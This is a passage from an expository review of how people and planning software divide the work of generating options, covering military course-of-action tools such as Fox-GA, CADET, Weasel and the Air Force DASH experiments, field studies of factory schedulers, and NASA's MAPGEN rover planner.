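Rare errors may also be harder to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers already treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. This saves time when the plan is sound and the agent follows it, but each success gives people less reason to check the next plan. Participants in the repair study knew that their drafts might contain errors, yet they still checked less carefully as the session went on.

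## Military course-of-action tools tried with staff officers

People in the language-model studies usually saw one draft and were not required to think of another. Military staff procedures, however, call for several courses of action before the commander chooses one, so coming up with alternatives is a separate step that produces its own paperwork.

Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe the US Army's planning process. It typically starts with at least three substantively different courses of action, each consisting of a map sketch and a written statement. At this stage, each course of action contains only a few large tasks. A team of officers then spends two to eight hours assigning units, routes and supplies, and wargaming, which means talking through how the enemy might react and how they would respond. They record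 the result in a synchronisation matrix, a large table with time periods across the top and types of activity down the side. The staff then compares the options and recommends one to the commander.

Software can generate outline courses of action, fill in the details of an outline, or test a plan that the staff has already made. Testing leaves the most planning to the staff. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* describes a prototype for testing plans and justifies it on the grounds that staffs who wargame by hand can consider very few alternatives. SWAP, a planning aid from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, can also simulate a course of action.

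### Fox-GA: the program proposes and the officer picks

*FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) describes Fox, a program that generates outline courses of action. Fox uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It represents each course of action as a string of 36 ones and zeros, which encode ten features such as how the force divides. It starts with random strings, pairs them up, and swaps the ends of each pair to produce two new strings, occasionally flipping a digit. A fast, crude simulation plays each new plan against six possible enemy plans, and the plan's score is its average result.

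Such a search tends to end with many near-copies of one good plan unless a further rule prevents it. Fox therefore compares each pair of parents with their two children and keeps the best plan, plus the next best one from a different family. Each family divides the force in a different way, because officers saw those divisions as truly different options. The families work much like the limbs in Gettys's trees of ideas.

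Fox could score 3,000 plans a minute, while a staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to play one plan against one enemy plan by hand. Fox showed the officer the best 10 to 20. The officer created none of the plans, but kept three to five for detailed work, or changed settings such as the acceptable risk and ran the search again.

Officers could also disagree with Fox's ranking, for example because it averages each plan's scores against the enemy plans. In a hypothetical case, a plan that scores 8 against five enemy plans and 2 against the sixth averages 7 and ranks above a plan that scores 6.5 against all six. A cautious commander may prefer the second plan.

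A simpler search using Fox's simulation returned plans from 45 families, compared with 23 for Fox, but Fox's plans scored higher in that simulation within any given family. Hayes and Schlabach preferred Fox's smaller, higher-scoring set. However, an unusual plan could be dropped before an officer saw it if the simulation did not capture its strengths.

*Designing Experience-Centered Planning Support Systems* (Fiebig, 1999) reports two evaluations in which Fox significantly widened the range of options that expert planners considered. This is useful because experts often consider only a few. However, the planners may have just read the additional options without proposing any themselves.

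### CADET: the officer sketches and the program expands

CADET divides the work the other way round. The officer enters a sketch and statement, usually with two to 20 large tasks, and the program expands them into up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds. It breaks the tasks into smaller ones, assigns units to them, works out times and routes, and estimates losses and supplies. It also predicts enemy reactions and adds responses. The officer can then edit the detailed plan or change the outline and run the program again.

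Kott and colleagues considered methods that would also devise the strategy, but rejected them partly because the plan had to follow the commander's concept. They put less emphasis on step-by-step collaboration, which they thought was slow and poorly understood, than on producing a complete draft that the officer could change afterwards. If an officer enters 20 tasks and the program returns 500 actions, the officer has contributed 4% of the plan by count but has supplied the whole approach.

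To test CADET, the researchers found five brigade exercises for which the staffs' original plans survived, and gave the program the same sketches the staffs had used. A retired officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing each result and changed or deleted no more than 2% to 3% of the entries. Nine judges, most of them serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, then graded the plans without knowing who or what had made them. In case the judges were biased for or against computers, the researchers prepared every plan in two styles, one uniform and tidy, the other with the spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations of a handmade plan.

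The staffs' plans scored an average of 4.4 out of 10 and CADET's scored 4.2, on a scale where 5 meant typical Army quality. The difference was far from significant, but that doesn't prove the plans were equally good. Each judge graded four plans, for a total of about 18 gradings per side. With a standard deviation of about 2, the true difference could be more than a point in either direction.

Kott and colleagues point out that CADET scored higher, 4.4 to 3.9, when each side's plans kept their original style, but this compares CADET's tidy plans with the staffs' untidy ones. Judging by the published averages, the staffs' plans scored about 4.9 when the researchers tidied them up, and CADET's scored about 4.0 with added mistakes. The staffs were therefore about half a point ahead when both sets of plans were tidy, and almost level with CADET when both were untidy. These differences are small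 enough to be due to chance, but tidying the staffs' plans seems to have mattered at least as much as who had filled in the details.

CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, compared with 16 for the staffs'. Nobody had recorded the staffs' hours, so the 16 is an estimate from people who knew similar exercises. The 0.4 excludes the time to enter the sketch, because the researchers expected sketches to arrive in digital form. In a few cases the original statement was missing and the researchers reconstructed it partly from the staff's finished plan, so CADET's input may have included some of the officers' detailed work.

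### Officers draw their own outlines

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in which officers used CADET themselves. They drew their outlines in COA Creator, which stored the meaning of each symbol so that CADET could use it, and wrote the statement with another tool.

Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part. Kott and colleagues mention two teams of eight, but the earlier account has two groups of four. After four hours of training, each group planned one scenario with the software and another by hand, in opposite orders. For each scenario, they had to deliver three outlines and a detailed plan for the one they thought best.

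The officers edited 10% to 15% of the entries in CADET's plans, several times as many as the retired officer had. Rasch and colleagues took this as a sign that the officers agreed with the rest. But the officers had trouble understanding the synchronisation matrix, which was unusually large and detailed, so they may have left some entries alone because they couldn't follow them. The researchers suggest that such a table is useful shorthand for the person who made the plan but doesn't explain it well to others.

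Officers also wanted to change the detailed plan and have the sketch update to match, which the software could not do. If reading the details gave an officer an idea for a different approach, the officer had to redraw the sketch.

The trial was prompted partly by a fear that such software would make plans predictable. Rasch and colleagues saw no sign of this, which they attributed to the officers' complete freedom in drawing the outlines. They also hoped that faster detailed planning would let staffs explore more unconventional options, but the trial could not test this because both groups had to produce exactly three outlines, with or without the software. They made no statistical claims because there were so few sessions, but they estimated that the software could save several hours of detailed planning. Entering the sketch, however, might take as long as drawing it by hand.

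The Air Force also developed a sketching tool, COA Sketch, which Calhoun and Monk (2009) describe in *Strategy Planning Visualization Tool (SPVT) for the Air Operations Center (AOC)*. It was meant to give strategy planners one workspace instead of several tools and a lot of copying between them. The existing method had the nickname "Bunch of Old Guys Sitting Around the Table". COA Sketch was designed to capture what those planners came up with, so they still produced the outline.

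### Weasel: a list of enemy options with a gap in it

Staffs also have to imagine what the enemy might do. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, describes a program that lists every enemy option consistent with the user's assumptions. The user can turn some rules about enemy behaviour on or off, change the options by hand, and choose which ones to plan against.

Eighteen Army and Air Force personnel tested its output on three scenarios. Thirteen had less than six years of experience, and the other five counted as experts. Each person worked through the scenarios in three different ways:

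- They listed options by hand, then chose between their own list and Weasel's.
- They listed options by hand, then revised their list after seeing Weasel's.
- They saw Weasel's list first, then wrote their own, with permission to copy.

Two evaluators graded the lists. Weasel significantly improved the less experienced planners' lists (p = 0.0002) but not the experts' (p = 0.251), and with its help the two groups no longer differed significantly. With only five experts, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The gains may also overstate what people learned from the program, because someone could have improved their score by replacing a weak list with Weasel's, without adding an option of their own. Hayes and colleagues do not report how many options in the final lists were people's own.

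In one scenario, a whole type of enemy option was deliberately left out of Weasel's list. Only one person working by hand made the same omission. Five people using Weasel did, three of them experts, although the paper also gives the total as three rather than five. The average quality of the lists did not fall.

According to Hayes and colleagues, the flight-planning research had found that people were less likely to adopt a computer's poor suggestion if they explored the problem themselves before seeing it. They did not find a similar effect with Weasel, although people wrote down their own options first in two of the three methods. Four of the five people who repeated the omission had listed their own options first. About three would be expected by chance, since two-thirds of the sessions began that way, so the result does not suggest that drafting first is harmful. But listing their own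 options first may not be enough to make people notice what is missing from a computer's list.

### When the machine drafts the whole option

Language models can write the outline and the details together. COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory described in 2024, takes a description of the mission in text and images and produces courses of action within seconds. The commander can comment on these in ordinary language, and the program revises them. The researchers tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II and compared it with other AI methods, not with human staffs. The models from that time are now obsolete, but later trials have divided the work between people and software in much the same way.

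In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams from companies and the military quickly build planning tools, and military operators try them on simulated problems. The Air Force's main claims about the first three experiments follow.

| Experiment | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
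| DASH 1 | People with software dealt with twice as many problems | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors at about the human rate |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations in under ten seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | Accuracy about equal to people's |
| DASH 3 | Courses of action in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | More than people produced, from at least one tool | 97% valid from the best tool, compared with 48% from people |

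The DASH 1 results come from the Air Force's initial analysis, which the news outlet Breaking Defense took from a press release. DASH 1 is the only one of the three comparisons that clearly concerns people working with the software. Its results suggest that the tools helped operators do more, but a count of valid solutions does not show whether the operator or the software thought of each one.

### Three hundred options per problem

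Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or around 300 per problem. If an officer took a minute to check each solution, checking those for a single problem would take five hours.

Many of them would need checking. The same official article, reprinted by MilitarySpot as *Air Force Using AI in Complex Battlespaces*, mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, if errors were independent, a commander who saw five options would have an 83% chance of seeing at least one invalid one. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said the machines were about 400 times as fast as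 a human staff, but that people would still have to make sure the options were viable.

In practice, software would have to cut the 300 options down to a number that people can read, as Fox did, and its ranking would then determine which ones people considered. The total is also a poor measure of variety because, as with the parking ideas, all 300 could be variations on a single idea.

### The best tool against people outside their specialty

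DASH 3, held in September 2025, focused on generating full courses of action. Seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force squadron that hosts the experiments, together with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the official results. The time figures do not quite agree. Going from 19 minutes to under one would save about 95% of the time, but the article describes the machines as "up to 90% faster". The two figures may come from different tools or tasks.

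The comparison of 97% with 48% is between the best of several tools and the typical human result. Henley gives no validity figure for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour to solve them under constant pressure. Some operators were quite junior, and one had no experience with some of the equipment. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for the systems and data they knew.

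People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. People forgot or misremembered parts of it and the best software did not, an advantage that would also matter in a war. But the company behind the best tool had first standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a usable form. The published times do not appear to include this work, just as CADET's did not include entering the sketch. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

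These figures compare machines with people, so they do not show what a person and a machine achieved together. The closest evidence is a comment from Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, who called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This suggests that operators expected to change the outputs or add to them, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many options they changed or whether they added their own.

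The organisers of the course-of-action sprint do not seem to have set out to count who came up with the options that teams chose. That is not among the sprint's questions listed in a notice on BidNet Direct, a website for public contracts: how many opportunities for a decision the human-machine team recognised or missed, how quickly and accurately it decided, how confident the operator was in the machine's solution, and what the software needed.

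### Official reports from 2026

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes MASH, a two-week experiment in 2026 that tested whether different AI tools could work together within one decision process. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines.

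In another DASH in July, a Space Force member led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), which again emphasizes speed, says the teams built tools to recommend actions and quickly generate courses of action.

Nearly everything known about these experiments comes from the Air Force, either directly or through reporters who relied on its press releases and officers. Henley, who wrote several of the accounts, works in an Air Force public affairs office. The figures may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check how the evaluators defined a valid option, how many people took part, or how much the results varied. CADET's developers also tested their own system, but they published the number of judges, the grading scale and the spread of the grades, so readers can see that the small difference proves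 little.

### Sketch, then expand, or generate, then choose

The tools differ most in who supplies the outline.

| Tool | Outline | Detail | Person's remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox-GA | Program | Staff, later | Adjust settings, pick three to five options |
| CADET with a sketching tool | Officer | Program | Edit the plan or redraw the outline |
| Weasel | Program, from the user's assumptions | None, since the options remain outlines | Change and pick options |
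| COA-GPT | Program | Program | Comment and approve |
| DASH 3 tools | Program | Program | Check, choose and build on options |

CADET cannot start without a course of action, so a person has to originate each one. The program saves time mostly on the detailed work, where the judges found no clear difference in quality. Generating the options by machine also saves the time needed to think of an outline, and it can turn up approaches that a tired staff would miss. But it shifts people's effort to checking, and the Weasel experiment suggests that even experts can overlook what a generated list leaves out.

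None of these trials compared the outlines themselves. To do that, researchers could have staffs record three outlines and a program generate three more, then expand all six with the same software so that differences in detail or neatness would not reveal which were the program's. Officers new to the plans could then grade them and choose one. If staffs were allowed to add outlines after seeing the program's, researchers could also see whether the machine's options had prompted new ideas or merely replaced the staff's own.

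## Field studies of factory schedulers and their software

Factory schedulers may use one program every day for years, whereas the officers in the military trials used theirs for a few days at most. People also start acting on a factory schedule within hours. Researchers who watched schedulers at work found that they often change the program's schedule, and that some enter false information so that the program produces the schedule they want. A plan that a person devised can then appear in the company's records as machine-generated.

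### A scheduler's morning

A production scheduler decides which jobs a factory will run on which machines, in what order and when. McKay and Wiers (2006), in *The Human Factor in Planning and Scheduling*, describe a typical day. The scheduler starts by finding out what the factory built in the last 24 hours, what stock it has and what it has to ship. The scheduler then deals with crises, such as an urgent order whose machine has broken down.

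The scheduler may solve a crisis by moving jobs, but also by finding another crew, changing a quantity or negotiating a new date. These decisions are then fixed, and the rest of the schedule has to fit around them. The scheduler looks for problems the changes will cause later, then fills in the routine work mechanically.

At one factory, the scheduler had to assess the situation and identify the crises before the day supervisors arrived at 6:30. The scheduler then had 20 minutes to rework the schedule before a production meeting at 6:50. The workers arrived at 7:00, and everything else had to be ready for a larger meeting at 8:00.

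Scheduling software is best suited to the routine work at the end of this sequence, after the scheduler has made the decisions that work must fit around.

### What the software takes for granted

A scheduling program needs a list of jobs, the steps in each job, the time each step takes, the machines that can do it, and the due dates. The program treats a schedule as feasible if it never requires a machine to do something it can't (such as drilling two parts at once), uses machines only when they are available, keeps each job's steps in the right order, and starts no job before its materials arrive. Among feasible schedules, the program looks for one that does well on its objective function, such as the number of late jobs.

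McKay and Wiers list ten further assumptions that usually go unstated. One is that a fairly small set of facts captures the main features of the problem. Others are that goals and constraints stay the same throughout the period, that a Monday is like any other day, and that a job does not harm the machine it runs on. Many models also assume that a job can be late if a penalty is applied, but a factory may have jobs that must be on time.

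According to MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, the theory behind the software also assumes that the list of jobs is fixed, although other people in the company are still changing it, and that the problem is solved once a schedule exists. Getting the schedule carried out can take far more of a scheduler's effort than drawing it up.

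An automated assembly line or a reliable work cell can often follow a computer's plan without changes. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988) used a preliminary field study to argue that the theory of scheduling job shops, factories where different products take different routes through the machines, applies only to such static situations.

Scheduling software also depends on the data people enter. *A History of Production Scheduling*, a chapter in the same 2006 handbook as McKay and Wiers's, cites a survey of manufacturers by LaForge and Craighead. Only 25% of the firms used scheduling that accounted for actual capacity limits in any part of their operations. In 48%, the scheduling system routinely received its data automatically. In 30%, people entered much of the data by hand, and in 21% they entered all of it. People who enter due dates or processing times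 can influence the schedule even if the software doesn't let them override it.

### What the model left out

Some early field researchers tried to describe schedulers' work in equations. In the 1960s, Hurst and McNamara reduced a textile-mill planner's rules for choosing machines to an equation, leaving out whatever they considered subjective. Dutton and Starbuck later used two equations to describe how another textile scheduler estimated running times for two machines. A program could have taken over the scheduler's job if such formulas had captured all of it.

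Kenneth McKay, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, found that much of a factory scheduler's job consisted of things that scheduling formulas leave out. McKay spent six months on each of two field studies, published in 1992. At one factory, McKay recorded about 250 non-routine decisions, which were those that did not follow obviously from the materials, jobs and machines available.

About 10% of all scheduling decisions were exceptions of this kind. Mostly ordinary events prompted them, such as a machine failure or a batch of wrong parts, but the resulting order of work was different almost every time. Wiers later reported a similar pattern in five field studies, where a program could have handled the routine tasks but a person had to deal with the exceptions.

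A program could make nine out of ten decisions. The person has more influence than that figure suggests when the exceptions come first and the routine jobs have to fit around them, just as CADET had to fit its details to the officer's sketch.

McKay also examined the information the scheduler used to turn an unworkable schedule into a workable one. Much of it could in principle have been programmed, but about 30% could not, for practical or legal reasons. One decision depended on a crew's attitude during training, which mattered only for one job on one shift on one day. In another case, the scheduler kept critical jobs away from a worker with an alcohol problem, a fact a company could hardly store in its scheduling database.

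The remainder matters as much as the 30%. Most of what this scheduler added was information that the model happened to lack, and better data collection could have supplied some of it. The 30% figure comes from a single case study more than 30 years ago, so it does not show what share of a scheduler's knowledge would be unavailable to a program today.

McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott found a scheduler at a printed circuit board assembly factory who used more than 100 rules of thumb to anticipate trouble. The scheduler tried to change the problem itself, including the available capacity, the customers' demands and even the technical characteristics of the machines. Cox and Zhang's users did something similar when they revised the planner's goals instead of directing its search.

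One scheduler kept four schedules: a "political" one for everyone else to see, a realistic one, an idealistic one, and an optimistic one that the scheduler passed on to the production line by word of mouth. McKay and Wiers report finding more than one schedule in every factory they had worked with. A researcher who collected only the official version could end up studying the one prepared for show.

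### How schedulers spend their time

Several British studies looked at schedulers' whole working day. Sarah Crawford, Bart MacCarthy and their colleagues developed methods for observing schedulers, interviewing them and later asking why they had made particular decisions. Jackson and colleagues used such methods in a field study of schedulers in different industries, published in 2004, and had the participants check the findings.

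According to MacCarthy's summary of that study, the schedulers spent little time creating schedules. In most cases an information system or a job-release system had generated the schedule, and the scheduler had to turn it into actual production. Some schedulers worked alone and others in teams, and their software ranged from very old to the latest, but they described much the same activities.

Jackson and colleagues divided schedulers' activities into three overlapping types. Formal tasks are set by the company, such as keeping the plant busy. Maintenance tasks, such as checking data from several sources, make the formal ones possible. Compensation tasks make up for a fault somewhere else, for example when nobody ordered a critical part on time. Most workarounds are compensation tasks, and MacCarthy points out that a company can reduce the need for them by fixing the fault.

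Later researchers timed schedulers' work. Larco, Fransoo and Wiers (2018), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, observed seven schedulers for a total of 19 eight-hour shifts. Other people or events triggered most of the schedulers' activities, but they also often interrupted themselves. Larco Martinelli, Fransoo and colleagues (2020), in *The scheduler's balancing act of sensing and reacting*, shadowed schedulers at a large company and emphasised that they pass on information and respond to requests as well as make decisions.

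These findings count against the idea that schedulers secretly write every schedule themselves. In most of the cases that Jackson and colleagues studied, the computer produced the first version. But the time schedulers spend changing a schedule is a poor measure of how much they shape it. A scheduler can spend seven hours on the telephone and ten seconds changing a date, and that change may determine what the factory makes that day.

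### One machine scheduled as two

McKay and Wiers give an example of a schedule that the software could not have produced. A factory had a two-stage machine whose stages were normally bolted and welded together. Its database listed the stages as a single machine, so the program could give it only one job at a time.

That day, the scheduled job needed only one of the machine's two stages. The scheduler realised that with a little work the factory could separate the stages and run a second job on the unused one. Entering this properly would have required changes to the scheduling and manufacturing database, and there was no time to make them. The scheduler wanted to book both jobs on the machine for the same time and get the paperwork to the factory floor immediately.

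The rules in the database did not allow such a schedule. McKay and Wiers argue that software for unstable factories should accept it anyway, and call this the ability to "lie to the computer". The entry correctly describes what the workers are about to do, and is false only as a description of the single machine in the database.

The scheduler clearly came up with this alternative. As with the rectangles that people repacked by hand, more computing time would not have helped, because the model excluded every schedule that used the machine for two jobs at once. If the software had refused the booking, the scheduler could still have assigned the second job to another machine in the system and told the workers which machine to actually use. The record would then have shown only an ordinary assignment.

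### What a workaround leaves in the record

The record can depend heavily on the method, as a hypothetical case shows. A program schedules a job on a press for Thursday, but the scheduler wants it to run on Tuesday because the only operator who does it well will be away from Wednesday. The scheduler can get the job moved in at least four ways.

| Workaround | What the scheduler does | What the system records |
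|---|---|---|
| Entering false data | Changes the due date from Friday to Tuesday and runs the program again | A machine-made schedule and what looks like a customer's new deadline |
| Fixing the job first | Locks the job to Tuesday, then lets the program schedule the rest | One locked job and a machine-made schedule around it |
| Keeping a second schedule | Writes Tuesday in a spreadsheet and tells the press operator | A job planned for Thursday that somehow finished on Tuesday |
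| Ignoring the output | Deletes the program's schedule and builds one by hand | A schedule made entirely by a person |

The scheduler has the same idea in all four cases, but the number of overrides counted might be zero, one or several dozen. Moving one job is closer to editing a plan than to originating one, but someone could use the same methods to impose a completely different schedule. The false due date is the hardest to spot because it looks like ordinary steering. A person who asks for an early finish normally lets the program work out the order of jobs, but this scheduler had already decided on the order and was looking for a due date that would produce it.

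The record can also overstate a person's contribution. McKay and Wiers mention a site where schedulers reportedly began each day by deleting the software's plan and making a new one by hand, which they describe as 100% rejection. Yet if the new plan had put 80% of the jobs in the same places, the schedulers would have rejected the software's authority more than the content of its plan. Establishing how much they had added would require keeping and comparing both plans.

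A researcher could find out what the false due dates changed by rerunning the program with the true ones, but would need to know which entries were false. This means asking the scheduler soon afterwards, as Crawford and MacCarthy's methods allow.

### Planners who neglected an adequate model

None of this shows that schedulers' changes improve production. Schedulers may be adding facts that the program lacks, or they may be making the schedule worse out of habit. Studying a factory where the program's model leaves out little of importance helps distinguish these two possibilities.

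In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers (2008) compared the proposals of a material requirements planning (MRP) system with planners' actual decisions. MRP software works back from the products a factory has to deliver to the parts it needs and the dates on which to order or make them. Fransoo and Wiers chose a setting where they judged that the system's model represented reality adequately. The planners systematically neglected most of the system's recommendations, and neglected more of them when the problem was more complex.

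The effect of complexity is hard to reconcile with the view that planners intervene mainly because they know better. McKay and Wiers themselves argue that a computer should have its greatest advantage on problems with many possible combinations. If the model is adequate, planners therefore have the least reason to depart from it when there is most to calculate.

The planners were not necessarily acting out of habit. A model that is adequate in general can still omit something important on a particular day, and this may happen more often on complicated days. Comparing people's decisions with a program's also shows only how much they differed, not which would have worked better.

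An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Action variety of planners* (2005), gives some evidence that planners were not just acting out of habit. Research on mental load suggests that people fall back on routine when a task gets harder, while control theory suggests that harder problems require a wider range of responses. In data from a chemical plant, planners used a greater variety of actions as their task became more complex, at least when they were not under time pressure. We would not expect that from people following a fixed habit, although varied actions can still be mistakes.

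### Do the changes make schedules worse?

The best evidence of harm comes from Wiers's 1996 quantitative study of four schedulers at a truck manufacturer. Wiers recorded the schedulers' actions, the disturbances they faced and production performance. Schedulers in charge of equivalent production units behaved quite differently. Some of their actions helped in the short term but did damage later.

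In a hypothetical case, a scheduler interrupts a long production run to rush a late order. The order goes out on time, but the machine needs two extra changeovers, and the lost hours make three other orders late the following week. The scheduler gets thanked for the rushed order and may never realize that rushing it delayed the others.

Schedulers in equivalent units should have acted more alike if the facts of each situation had determined their decisions, so some of the difference was probably personal style. That doesn't necessarily make any of their behaviour bad, since the pilots who disagreed about how widely to pass a storm had all made defensible choices. The sample was also small, with four schedulers at one company, and Wiers himself made clear how difficult it is to build a reliable quantitative model of such work.

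Wiers also found that a good schedule did not guarantee good performance. This weakens the case for the software too, because a program can raise a schedule's score without improving production, just as a human scheduler can lower the score without harming it.

Laboratory research suggests why people might reject good advice. Kleinmuntz suggested in 1990 that people are unwilling to settle for a technique they know is imperfect and believe, perhaps wrongly, that they can do better with more mental effort. In experiments by Muir and Moray, any sign of incompetence in an automated system reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect overall performance. A scheduler who has seen the program book a machine that was under repair may still distrust the program after someone has corrected the data.

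Planners' interventions can also fail on a larger scale. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves, where orders kept running late although planners rescheduled them and updated the expected lead times. Such updates can make the delays worse, because allowing more time for each order makes the system release orders earlier, which lengthens the queues at the machines. IESE Insight puts much of the blame on hierarchical planning systems, so it would be unfair to blame only the planners' judgement.

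The same scheduler can apply useful knowledge and harmful habits in a single morning. The evidence for useful knowledge is strongest in individual decisions, such as the one about the two-stage machine, where an observer can see which fact the program lacked. Researchers infer harmful habits from patterns across many decisions, mostly without knowing the reasons for them.

McKay and Wiers concede that there was too little research on human schedulers to support general quantitative conclusions, and that some of it was anecdotal. Statistical studies of overrides in shops and warehouses cover far more decisions, but an override log would not show that a due date was false. A factory could instead ask its scheduler to record the reason for each change before making it, and keep the program's original schedule. Researchers could then simulate both schedules against the breakdowns and deliveries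 that actually occurred. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a scheduler who persuades a supplier to deliver early changes the events as well as the schedule.

### Leaving part of the schedule open

Wiers advised designers to ask two questions before deciding how much a program should fix in advance: how uncertain the factory's work is, and whether people on the floor can compensate when something goes wrong. Together, the answers define four types of factory, or "shop".

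| Type of shop | Uncertainty | Can workers compensate? | Suggested division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Low | Little need | The program optimises in detail and the shop follows |
| Social | Low | Yes | The program recommends an order and workers adjust it |
| Stress | High | No | The program responds to disturbances by preset rules |
| Sociotechnical | High | Yes | People solve the problems and the program supports them |

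Ideally, the schedule in a social shop would recommend a time for each job and set limits on how far workers could move it. Workers could then swap two jobs when a tool breaks without having to trick the system, and the log would record who made the swap. In 2006, McKay and Wiers knew of no commercial system suited to the sociotechnical shop, the type of factory McKay had studied.

An earlier paper, *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks* (1997), also matched the division of work to the type of production unit and illustrated the idea with four cases. The cases make the advice easier to understand, but they do not test it against another division of work in the same factory.

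McKay and Wiers tried their advice in a plant that one or both of them visited every week or two for nine years. *Integrated decision support for planning, scheduling, and dispatching tasks* describes a design for a single planner responsible for everything from the daily schedule to the five-year plan. The software used the schedulers' own vocabulary. In one field study, people had four ways of expressing how much work a machine had, and the program accepted all four and converted between them. Its menus followed the working day, with different screens for the tasks at 6:00, 6:30 and 7:00, and some of them changed on Fridays.

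Schedulers could make each decision themselves or leave a group of decisions to the program, and they could change any result by hand. The version for the plant's job shop also let them enter assignments that the database did not allow, and they routinely did so. They modified about 30% of the daily reports, some only slightly.

The program did not necessarily originate the other 70%, because a report that nobody changed might already have contained assignments that the scheduler had forced in earlier. The long period of use is good evidence that schedulers found the system worth keeping, but without a comparison it cannot show that they made better schedules with it. The scheduler trusted the system, but a manager two levels up kept questioning whether its plans would work, so McKay and Wiers added reports that let readers inspect the information behind a decision.

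The handbook's history chapter also describes a scheduling system at a Japanese steel plant. The program built partial schedules and merged them, and the user could modify the result at any stage. Preparing a daily schedule took 30 minutes instead of three hours, but this saving does not show how much of the final schedule came from the user.

If schedulers could enter the real reason for a change instead of a false date, their contribution would be easier to see, and the company could update its model when the same reason kept coming up. But even a carefully designed log would leave out some of what schedulers know. A note that a worker drinks, for example, would be as much of a legal problem in a comment box as in a database.

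### Recent research on planners and algorithms

Research on production planning still concentrates on algorithms. In *Marrying math and mind*, a review of how planners and software work together, Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) found 59,404 articles on production planning published since 2000. Only 856 (1.4%) also matched their search terms for human factors. These keyword counts are rough, but after reading more closely and following up citations, the group had only 24 relevant papers.

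Azani and colleagues therefore also drew on research into forecasting and information systems. They conclude that how easy a system seems to use matters most when people are deciding whether to accept it. After that, how much they intervene in its solutions depends mainly on how useful they find it. Their guidelines leave the final decision to the planner and recommend systems that compensate for the limits of human calculation and use the planner's knowledge of current conditions.

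The review suggests how long a trial of schedulers using new AI tools should last, though it is not such a trial itself. In the first weeks, a scheduler may reject a good plan because the screen is confusing, while a year later the same person may change a plan because it is wrong about the factory. Researchers can learn much about what the scheduler knows only from the second kind of change, and they could easily mistake one for the other if they ended the study after a month.

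## Planning the Mars rovers' days with software

Like factory schedulers, the people who plan a Mars rover's day work to a deadline, but they cannot step in when something goes wrong. A signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover has usually finished the day's work before anyone on Earth sees how it went. Planners have used AI software for this job since 2004.

### Nineteen and a half hours

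When the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, each needed a new plan every sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The operations team wanted the latest data before starting and had to finish in time for the next transmission, which left 19.5 hours for all the work on the ground.

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the planning routine. The team first studied what the rover had sent back. Scientists then listed the observations they wanted, deliberately asking for more than the rover could do so that none of its capacity was wasted. An operator called the tactical activity planner combined these requests with engineering tasks in a schedule that respected the rover's power supply, the time available and the safety rules. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the schedule at an approval meeting, where the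 operator had to defend it. After that, the team turned the plan into low-level commands.

On earlier missions, people made such plans by hand and used software mainly to simulate them and flag broken rules. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) already had an editor of this kind, which stored each activity at a fixed time and could not help repair the faults it found. MAPGEN, which JPL built with NASA's Ames Research Center, kept that editor's interface and added an automated planner called EUROPA.

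### Moving one activity while the plan stays valid

EUROPA represents a plan as a set of constraints, much as O-Plan did in the 1990s. Many of them limit the gap between two events:

shortest gap ≤ time of second event − time of first event ≤ longest gap

The program can use a network of these limits to quickly calculate the earliest and latest time for every event. Each time in that range belongs to at least one valid plan, so the program can leave the exact times open and display one of those plans.

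In an invented example, a camera needs 25 minutes of heating just before it takes a ten-minute panorama. Heating cannot start before 8:00, and the panorama must end by 11:00. The panorama can therefore start any time from 8:25 to 10:50. The screen shows it at 9:00, with heating from 8:35. If the operator drags the panorama to 8:30, the software moves the heating to 8:05. If the operator tries to drag the panorama to 8:10, the panorama stops at 8:25. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

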